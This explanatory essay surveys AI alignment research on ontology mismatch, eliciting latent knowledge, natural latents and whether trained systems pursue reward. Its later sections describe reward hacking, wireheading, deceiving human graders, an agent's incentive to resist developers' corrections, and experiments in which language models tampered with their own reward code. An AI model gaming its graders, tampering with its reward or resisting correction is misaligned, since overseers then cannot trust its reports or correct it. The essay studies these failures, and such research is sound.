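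The obvious answer is that it need not do anything, since no ghost is unhappy. In clarifying *The Pointers Problem*, Demski accepts this answer and changes the example. Suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors. This is how you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three possible reactions:

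- You drop the explanations but keep the values, and go on thinking that lying and murder are wrong.
- You drop every value that you explained by ghosts. You still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, provided the dancing isn't ceremonial, but you no longer care much about truth, life or family.
- You try to work out which values you would have come to hold anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted, and keep only the first kind.

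A successor with a complete model of your mind could predict how you would react to discovering that ghosts don't exist. It could act on that prediction if you would trust your reaction, but Demski supposes that you would not. The discovery would make your beliefs incoherent, and although you would eventually settle on something, you have no reason now to think it would be good. You would want to consider carefully what counts as good reasoning in a world without ghosts, so the successor would be wrong to treat your first reaction as your true values. Demski considers this need for philosophical help the essence of ontology mismatch.

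Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, was not very worried by the example, because most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in them will still protect their family. Another commenter pointed out that a person who lights incense for ghosts may also like the smell or want to fit in with the neighbors. Ghosts do not exist, so something else must explain the habit, and part of that explanation may be a value worth serving.

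These replies are convincing for a person who loses one belief and keeps the rest of their model, but less reassuring about a successor that never had the person's model. The successor might predict the world accurately with concepts so different that it has no variable for families either.

### Translating a concept or trusting an estimate

Demski's main example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as poor sleep, low mood and tiredness, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. The two models lead to different treatments. Curing insomnia leaves the hidden condition in place if there is one, but if insomnia and low mood keep each other going, curing the insomnia may help to end both.

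Suppose that people want to eliminate depression, but the successor's model is too detailed for them to hold in their heads and has no variable called "depression". The successor could aim to convince people that it has cured depression, but that would only deceive them. It could use the human model instead, but then it would give up the knowledge that makes it useful.

Wentworth would have the successor translate the human variable by looking for a function of its own variables that behaves as the human variable is supposed to. This function might measure how strongly the symptoms sustain one another, and the successor would then try to reduce it. Where no such function exists, as with ghosts, the translation should report an error instead of returning a wrong answer, which De Blanc's search does not do.

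Demski thinks this is close to right but has two objections. First, there may be no good translation. The human model treats depression as a hidden variable, a fact that could in principle differ while everything else stays the same. Two people with identical symptoms might therefore not be equally depressed, but the successor's model has nothing to represent that difference. Demski would like a design that copes with such cases as a consequence of its goal, without a separate rule. Second, he sees no strong reason for the people the successor serves to want a translation.

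Demski thinks people want a successor whose estimates track the truth about depression. They can form beliefs about whether it does without understanding its model, because they can watch what it does and examine how its designers built it. Demski compares the successor to a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. You might trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you could not follow the theory. Demski proposes that AI systems maximize values according to models that humans believe track what people care about.

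The successor's estimate has to match the truth as people conceive of it, rather than people's own estimate of that truth. Suppose the farmer judges 100 fields as healthy or unhealthy and is right about 80. One machine is right about 95 of them. Another perfectly predicts what the farmer will say, so it is also right about 80. If the farmer chooses the machine that agrees with him more often, he will choose the second, which agrees with him about all 100 fields, while the first can agree with him about at most 85.

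Wentworth liked this proposal and had come to think that something like it is needed at some level. But it depends entirely on how well people can judge whom to trust. The psychiatrist's patients can rely on universities and prize committees that the psychiatrist does not control. People would have much weaker grounds for trusting a successor that could forge its credentials, or explain itself persuasively whether or not it was right.

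### Learning the principal's prior

Demski goes further and argues that a successor should learn its principal's prior beliefs as well as its values. Suppose the farmer and the machine both score a harmless soil bacterium at 10 and a harmful one at −20. The machine gives a probability of 0.9 to its being harmless, and the farmer gives 0.2:

- By the machine's beliefs, releasing it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
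- By the farmer's beliefs, releasing it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14.

The farmer and the machine share a utility function, but the farmer still has good reason to stop the machine. If the farmer has good reason to trust how the machine learned about bacteria, then updating the farmer's own prior on the evidence would support the machine's conclusion, and a machine that started from that prior would also arrive at 0.9. So Demski thinks using the principal's prior loses nothing when the principal would trust the machine, and prevents unwelcome plans when the principal would not.

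Many readers disliked a similar suggestion Demski made earlier, because real human beliefs are often irrational. He replies that the successor should learn the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not the one that best fits their behavior. The same applies to ghosts, where the successor can draw on people's plentiful experience of valuing something that turns out not to exist. It should learn their views about better and worse ways to deal with this. Demski therefore doubts that researchers can find a general method for matching one model to another and impose it from outside, or that they need to.

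Wentworth disagreed with the last point. He thought that a general method probably exists, as long as it is allowed to report errors, and that errors should be rare if different minds tend to form the same high-level concepts. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to respond to an error, and that the best solution would need philosophical tools of the kind Demski wants.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Wentworth's method would handle concepts like trees and tables, and Demski's would be needed for concepts like ghosts. The more often translation fails, the more often Demski's method would be needed.

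### A loose model that better ones refine

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a way for an agent to keep one utility function while its detailed model of the world changes. The agent has a fixed, loose model and many detailed hypotheses that refine it. The loose model lists broad states, gives each a score, and limits how one state can lead to another, without specifying exact probabilities.

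For example, the farmer's loose model might only classify soil as healthy or poor and give healthy soil between a 20% and a 90% chance of surviving a year of heavy ploughing. One detailed hypothesis could describe the soil by its chemistry and another by its microbes. Each comes with an interpretation that classifies every detailed state as "healthy" or "poor", and its predictions must stay within the loose model's limits. Each detailed state gets the score of the broad state it belongs to, so the agent can still score outcomes even though new evidence may lead it to abandon the chemical hypothesis for the microbial one.

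De Blanc's agent has to work out a map from the structure of two models, whereas each hypothesis in Kosoy's design already includes its map, so a change of hypothesis causes no crisis. But the loose model has to be loose enough to fit however the world turns out to be. Two hypotheses may also predict identical observations under different interpretations, in which case the agent cannot use evidence to determine which one has the right scores. Kosoy leaves open what the agent can be guaranteed to learn in these cases.

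Kosoy agrees with Demski that the successor should use its principal's prior and utility function, but notes a puzzle. To infer a person's values and prior from their behavior, the successor has to assume that the person acts nearly optimally by that prior. If it then uses the same values and prior, it seems unable to do any better than the person.

Kosoy answers that the farm machine has different means of observing and acting from the farmer's. It can have sensors in every field and work all night. She treats intelligence as a kind of equipment too, because a programmable computer is one of the things an agent can observe and act on. An agent with a better computer can run calculations and consider hypotheses that the farmer could not, while still judging the results by the farmer's prior.

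### Asking a predictor what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study the same problem in a system that developers train instead of designing by hand. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It has a *predictor*, a neural network that takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People watch the predicted videos and choose the sequence whose result looks best.

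A plan too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video, the network must in some sense represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the network to report what it represents. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

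The natural first attempt is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different kinds of reporter would answer these training questions correctly. The *direct translator* translates the facts in the predictor's model into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

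| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and people can tell | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and the reporters agree on those. If some labels are wrong, the simulator fits the training data better because it copies people's mistakes. Choosing the machine that agrees with the farmer has the same problem.

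Christiano and colleagues test proposed solutions by looking for any plausible case in which each would fail. Several proposals try to get better labels:

- One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then say what really happened. But a reporter could simulate the best conclusion that any person could reach, and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.
- AI assistants could teach people more science. But training a network may uncover useful knowledge more cheaply than any process that people can follow, so they might never catch up.
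- People could adopt whatever model predicts best. But the best model might have no variable for the diamond, and then they could not use it to label anything except the video. This is an ontological crisis for the people themselves.

Other proposals penalize complexity or computing time to discourage the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favor the translator. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's model diverges from the human one, and beyond some point the simulator is simpler. Penalties on computing time face a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues find them harder to rule out. Both penalties therefore become less reliable as the successor's concepts diverge from its principal's, which is when the principal most needs them.

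The report deals only with what it calls the narrow version of the problem, in which the question is clear and an answer is plainly right or wrong, such as whether a diamond is in the vault. This version excludes questions about ghosts and about whether anything in the predictor's model counts as depression.

### Progress since 2021

No one has solved the problem in general, and a theorem shows that one family of solutions cannot be guaranteed to work. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training that rewards a system's answers without using information about its internal workings. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, the training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one, unless the method favors some systems over others that perform equally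 well. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator.

The first result is that honesty is not guaranteed, with no estimate of how often training fails. It assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the AI's model. So honesty is not guaranteed even without this ontology mismatch, and the mismatch also makes honesty hard to define.

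*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a method intended to influence which kind of system training produces. Developers train a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. When they use the model, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. They hope it will extend the pattern beyond any evaluator it has met, but they cannot tell from the training data whether it has done so correctly.

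*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for drawing out a model's knowledge without human labels. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On guessing the gender of a blog's author, a task where models are much better than people, it drew out more of the model's ability than imperfect human labels did. The researchers then tested a concept that the model had no reason to treat as important, by deciding, without telling the model, that a good poem was one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. It can recover a concept that is already prominent in the successor's model, but it cannot identify which concept the principal has in mind.

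Even when a model has the right concept, methods for eliciting it can pick up a more prominent one instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of them at random. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with that solution. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easier, labelled questions, including some that read the model's internal activity. Performance fell most when the distraction was most prominent. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up political leaning even when the model was asked about factual accuracy. Combining methods helped only partly, and Canavan and colleagues found no reliable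 method.

Reading a model's internal activity can still reveal things its words do not. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one language model, the oracle, to take another's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. In one test, developers had trained the other model to make a user guess a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word. It also recovered facts and harmful tendencies that developers had trained into models but that did not appear in the text. People can describe and check all of these. The experiments do not test whether an oracle could report on a concept that people lack, or answer a question about a concept that the model being read lacks.

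The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself moved towards explaining how networks produce their predictions. Its 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still tries to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to, but it looks for something unusual in the mechanism behind the prediction, which would not require a full dictionary between the two models. *Returning to ARC*, written by ARC's new executive director in 2026, describes the present plan, which is to explain mechanistically why a network does well in training and use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere. Such an explanation might show that a model answers truthfully only when its input looks like training.

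The plan relies on two bets. The director thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

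## Conditions under which a concept survives a change of model

Wentworth expected that there was a general way to translate concepts between models, and that it would often work if different minds tend to form the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which such a translation is certain to exist. Translation is difficult because two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. A successor that predicts soil tests perfectly may therefore have nothing in its model that corresponds to "soil health".

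Suppose the farmer and the machine each have a probabilistic model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as test results from the north and south halves of a field. The two models give the same probability to every combination of results but use different latent variables to explain them. The farmer's latent, $\Lambda_F$, might be soil health, and the machine's, $\Lambda_M$, a long list of microbe counts. The farmer wants to be sure that $\Lambda_F$ is a function of $\Lambda_M$, whatever $\Lambda_M$ is, so that anyone who knew $\Lambda_M$ could in principle work out $\Lambda_F$.

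### Mediation and redundancy

A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between two observables if they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help to predict later rolls, but only because they are evidence about the bias. They don't help someone who already knows the bias.

A latent $\Lambda$ is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, a bicycle's color is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any one patch shows the color.

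A *natural latent* is a latent that both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Temperature is redundant because you can estimate it from either of two distant chunks of the gas, each containing a great many molecules, and get nearly the same result. It mediates because collisions constantly scramble the molecules' motion, so once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of the other. Both conditions hold only approximately, as they do in most real cases.

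Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Intuitively, whatever information the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to go through the mediator. Both observables contain the redundant latent, so the mediator must contain it too.

In the exact case, the mediator $\Lambda$ determines the redundant latent $\Lambda'$. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself and must be constant for that value of $\Lambda$.

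The approximate version measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{red}$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once you know $\Lambda$ is

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

### When a translation is certain to exist

The translatability theorem assumes that each agent's latents mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so each model fully explains the correlation between the two sets of results. The farmer can then guarantee that $\Lambda_F$ is a function of $\Lambda_M$ if and only if $\Lambda_F$ is a natural latent.

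The "if" half follows directly from the main theorem. The machine's latent mediates and the farmer's is redundant, so the machine's determines the farmer's.

The "only if" half holds because the farmer's guarantee has to cover every latent the machine might use. The machine could use the northern results as its latent, so that $\Lambda_M = X_1$. This choice is permitted because $X_1$ trivially mediates, since $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. The guarantee then requires $\Lambda_F$ to be a function of $X_1$. The machine could equally choose $X_2$, so $\Lambda_F$ must also be a function of $X_2$. $\Lambda_F$ is therefore redundant, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

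For example, suppose a field is equally likely to be healthy or poor, and the farmer tests its northern and southern halves with one strip each, which is right 90% of the time. Health mediates between the strips, but it isn't redundant because a single strip may be wrong. A machine whose only latent is the northern strip's result could predict both strips as well as the farmer does, but that latent would match the field's health only 90% of the time. No other concept is a natural latent here either, because all four combinations of results are possible, so only trivial facts can be read with certainty from each strip on its own.

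Now suppose the farmer uses nine strips in each half, and their errors are independent. The majority result in either half is right more than 99.9% of the time, so health is very nearly a natural latent. Any latents that explain how the two halves' results are related will then nearly determine health.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

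The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\epsilon_{med} = 0$. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually, but not always, has the same median. Averaged over all possible coins, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, the bias determines that median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

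A rough check gives a similar value for the redundancy error. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the batches. If Carol knows that both batches were mostly heads, getting 900 heads in the first is still a reason to expect about 900 in the second. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent, because either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

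The small average also doesn't show that almost all the error comes from coins that are close to fair. An agent that could choose the coins might choose a fair one every time, and then the bound for a typical coin would no longer apply.

### How far the theorem helps with values

The same problem arises when a successor changes the world it is predicting. "Healthy soil" and "soil that tests healthy" nearly always coincide while nobody interferes with the strips. Both can then be approximate natural latents over the results. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so under the theorem they count as the same concept with different labels. When the machine starts to doctor the strips, mismatches between the two, previously rare, become common.

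The theorem also assumes that the farmer and the machine make the same predictions about the observables. Its error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for different predictions. Yet a successor is useful partly because it predicts better. If the machine knows that a buried drain carries fertilizer from one half of the field to the other, and the farmer doesn't, they will disagree about how often the two halves' results match, and the theorem's guarantee will no longer apply.

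The farmer could choose the observables more carefully, because the two agents need to agree only on $X_1$ and $X_2$ and how to separate them. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains how they interact, a natural latent over those parts will carry over. But the farmer most needs "soil health" to carry over to untried plans, where the agents have no shared observations to check.

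Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may be hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. A translation can also be correct and still fail to capture what someone meant. For example, if someone believes that angry ghosts cause storms, the nearest match for the ghosts' mood might be air pressure.

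Having a translation also doesn't motivate the machine to use it. Ngo distinguishes understanding what people want from being motivated to pursue it. In *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on his research, Wentworth hopes to find a suitable target among an AI's internal concepts and then, as a separate step, redirect the AI's search towards it.

### Whether different systems form the same concepts

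The theorems do not establish how often natural latents exist. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

Wentworth's main example is again a gas. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, until the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. *The Plan* argues that this is a fact about the gas, which holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

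Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, accepts the theorems but challenges the hypothesis, even for gases. To define a gas's entropy, an observer must decide how finely to group its microscopic states, and the physics does not determine that choice. Temperature also corresponds to different microscopic properties in a gas of molecules and in radiation. The second objection seems weaker, because a natural latent only has to be shared by the parts of one system. The first counts against the idea that there is a single correct set of concepts in nature, though observers who interact with gases on a similar scale might still agree.

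Trained neural networks provide more direct evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality. They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten pictures that the vision model represented most similarly to that picture and the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that caption, then measured the overlap between the two sets. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reported that vision and language models also share distinctions in meaning that match human judgements.

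*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this test detects agreement only about broad categories. With 1,024 pairs to choose from, a picture's nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, each model found closer matches, but a vision model and a language model usually found different ones, and their overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The models agreed about which things were cars, for example, but one might group cars by pose and the other by make.

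Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer matched vision models better. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, used cleaner, more informative captions and recovered the trend for general knowledge and science questions, but found no significant trend for mathematics problems. With these captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 pairs, so they do not answer the objection about fine detail.

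*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigned each word the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation approximately aligned these directions between language and vision models. Inserting a word's direction from a text-only model into a vision-language model's representation of one image region changed what the second model reported seeing in that region and nowhere else. This is stronger evidence of a shared concept than overlap alone, because the inserted direction affected the second model's behavior.

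Some of the similarity between models may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones. Their common architecture therefore explains part of the resemblance. The trained models were alike mainly in how they represented their inputs, not in how they reasoned. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, also dispute the claim that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations.

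Stakenborg thinks the convergence is real but has a simpler explanation. People made all the training data, and they photographed things that interested them and wrote about the same things. A system trained on simulations of quantum physics or on protein folding might form quite different concepts. If so, a principal can expect to share concepts with its successor as long as the successor learns mainly from human material, but if the successor gathers its own data, its concepts might drift away from the principal's. The agreement found so far is also strongest for broad categories, and the difference between healthy soil and soil that tests healthy is a fine one.

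### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, while a world model contains many concepts that overlap and depend on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with such systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small, so it helps to put shared material in its own notebook. For example, one notebook on differential equations can serve questions about both fluids and animal populations.

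*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools, and each of three words is then equally likely to be either of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits. But the two words together contain only 3 bits of information, because both reveal the topic. Storing the topic once and then one bit for each word reduces this to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits. The topic is also an exact natural latent, since any word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known.

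A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions requires no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same material must have approximately corresponding latents. Two agents who organize their knowledge this well could therefore translate many concepts at once. This result places a stronger condition on the successor than the natural-latent theorem does, because the successor's model must be well organized as well as explain the observations.

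Demski notes that a perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. The theory also starts from a given set of questions. A successor that needs to answer different questions than its principal does may have good reason to organize its knowledge differently.

In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples than his own, in which the latents are the biases of many dice. Concepts of similar size are also a problem for the present conditions. In a picture of a tree, for instance, one latent might describe the whole tree and another a large branch. The conditions work best when the tree is much larger than the branch, so that the tree's overall shape is clear without looking at the branch.

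Kirchner used the theory's cost measure to compare methods of extracting concepts from small language models. In a test with concepts he had planted, one method achieved 86% of the possible saving. But he did not test whether two good representations yield the same concepts, which is the part of the theory that matters most for translation.

### Concepts that may depend on human minds

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs, teacups, coins and trees as examples, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post proposes trying the mathematics on a list of concepts that starts with balls, oranges and an enclosed gas, moves on to dogs, and ends with monogamy and consciousness, but it does not yet work through them. One reader doubted that even "chair" would qualify, since what rocking chairs and airplane seats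 have in common is that a person can sit on them.

A reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humor may be natural only to minds built like ours. One reply is that a successor needs a concept of love to predict people, because love explains so much of what they do. But the reader also argued that the way people's values develop as they learn and reflect depends on how human minds work. A successor's concept of love could fit everything people have done so far and still extend to new cases differently from ours.

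Honesty raises a similar worry. Another reader, commenting on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, observed that people deceive ants when they set poisoned traps for them, but nobody calls this dishonest, because people do not think of ants as partners in communication. Similarly, a much more capable successor might have a good concept of honesty that does not apply to its dealings with us.

*The Plan* lists several gaps in the theory. Natural latents specify what information a high-level description should contain, but not how to represent it, what laws relate high-level variables to one another, or how to fill in realistic low-level detail. Wentworth considers it an even more open question how trained networks store the structure of their environment. Without an answer, a principal might know that "soil health" is a function of the successor's latents but not know where in the network to look for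 it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the agenda.

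## Whether trained AI systems pursue the reward signal

A successor that shares the principal's concepts may still acquire a different goal in training. In the arguments about buttons and delusion boxes, the machine seeks reward because its designers wrote a rule telling it to do so. Developers train a neural network without writing in such a rule, by adjusting the network until its behavior earns high reward. What goal the network then pursues, if any, is an open question.

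Turner raised this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about a common family of training methods called model-free policy gradients. In their simplest form, the network takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, receives a reward *r*, and training changes the network's settings $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the action and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward appears in the update, but the network need not represent it, predict it or care about it. On Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so it shapes a network's habits and does not have to become its goal.

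Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. In the essay's example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. A farm machine that keeps tending the fields after someone disconnects the reward button is not a reward optimizer, even if it earned many button presses in training.

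Demski replied that training cannot penalize a policy that models the feedback process accurately. Such a policy does what it predicts will earn reward, so it scores at least as well as the intended policy, and better wherever the feedback is mistaken. If a grader wrongly rejects 20 good answers in 1,000, a policy that always gives good answers earns 980 points, while one that predicts the grader can earn all 1,000.

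Turner answered that the order of learning may matter. A policy can fit the feedback perfectly and still never arise, because training only strengthens computations that already occur. People come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Similarly, a network that first learns to tend fields may already have that goal by the time it can understand the button, and so have no reason to adopt another.

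If Turner is right, a trained model should mostly continue the behavior that training strengthened, even when told that its grader rewards something else. Demski's argument implies that more training with the same kind of feedback will not remove a tendency to model the grader, and may strengthen it as the model gets better at predicting. Both could be right, since Turner's claim is about which policies training finds and Demski's is about which ones it can eliminate.

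Language models weaken the argument from order because they learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have a concept of reward that training could strengthen. Turner has accepted this point and now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though still unlikely to arise spontaneously. Brown and Young studied order more directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar test environments. They found that salient features had an important effect on how agents generalized, so a feature's salience may matter as well as the order of training.

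### Learners that plan with a value function

Turner's essay does not cover agents that plan with a world model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed one such design with Demski. In it, the agent imagines the results of several plans and scores them with a learned *value function*. After the agent acts, a separate process compares the outcome with the reward and adjusts the value function.

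Demski's first concern was that the agent has to learn what will be rewarded, whereas an observation-utility agent applies a function it already has. Byrnes replied that the agent also applies a function it already has, because it chooses plans with its current value function. He compared the reward process to an outsider who occasionally edits the agent's utility function. The agent might come to want control of its reward, as some people become hedonists, but he argued that it would not do so automatically. Demski found this reasonable but thought it would be hard to find evidence that would train the agent out of wanting to wirehead.

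Suppose the farm machine's value function adds up a weight for green fields and a weight for a high reading on the reward box, then subtracts the cost of the work. In training, the fields are green exactly when the reading is high, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the rewards equally well. Tending the fields costs 0.2 and rewiring the box costs nothing:

| Weight on green fields | Weight on the reading | Value of tending the fields | Value of rewiring the box |
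|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both machines choose by scoring the future with their present function, so in that respect both are observation-utility agents, but only the first leaves the box alone. Dewey's design relies on a designer to supply a suitable function, whereas here training supplies it, with no guarantee about the weights.

The order of learning could also matter in this example. If the first machine ever tried rewiring the box, it would receive a high reward, and the editing process would raise the weight on the reading. A machine that foresaw this would avoid trying, because it currently values the fields. But the same foresight would give it a reason to resist its developers' corrections, and Byrnes accepts that such an agent may have an incentive to subvert the editing process.

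Demski suggested that a learned value function should count as aligned only if its errors are never or almost never catastrophic, since being right on average is not enough. Byrnes proposed a weaker target for an agent that does nothing when every available action has a negative value. Such an agent would only need to assign a negative value to every catastrophic action, provided it could still do useful work and did not want to undermine this arrangement.

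### Three motives behind a high score

Developers often use "reward hacking" for any unwanted way of scoring highly, which covers several different things. Suppose a coding model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and instead it writes the expected answers into the program. It may have learned a trick that exploits a badly specified task. It may care about the grader's verdict and see this as the way to win it. Or it may care about the reward signal as such and see a good verdict as a way of raising the number. All three produce the same program, but they should come apart under the following changes:

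| What drives the model | The model learns that the grader now reads the code for quality | The model can overwrite the recorded reward without changing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A trick for badly specified tasks | It keeps using the trick | It has no particular reason to do so |
| The grader's verdict | It writes code that will impress the grader | It has no particular reason to do so |
| The reward signal itself | It writes code that will impress the grader, unless it can get the reward more directly | It overwrites the reward |

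Only the last motive is wireheading in the sense of the original button case. A model's written reasoning is not enough to tell which motive it has. A model that writes "This will get more reward" might be stating a final goal or a step towards some other goal, speaking loosely to mean "this will do well", or imitating how people write about AI. A model that cares about the verdict but not the reward number can still be dangerous, because it can win a verdict by deceiving whoever gives it, as models trained on human ratings have done.

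### From gaming a task to changing the reward

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether mild forms of gaming lead to worse ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then placed the models in a new setting where they could edit the code that computed their own reward.

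Models that had been through the whole series sometimes rewrote that code, although nobody had trained them to. They did this fewer than 50 times in about 33,000 trials. Training the models to stop the earlier, milder gaming reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The experiment shows that training on other tasks can lead models to tamper with their reward. It is weak evidence that the models valued reward, because a general habit of altering whatever records success would explain why they edited both the checklist and the reward code. The result also fits Turner's prediction, since the models nearly always left the reward code alone even though the researchers had designed the series of tasks to lead towards tampering.

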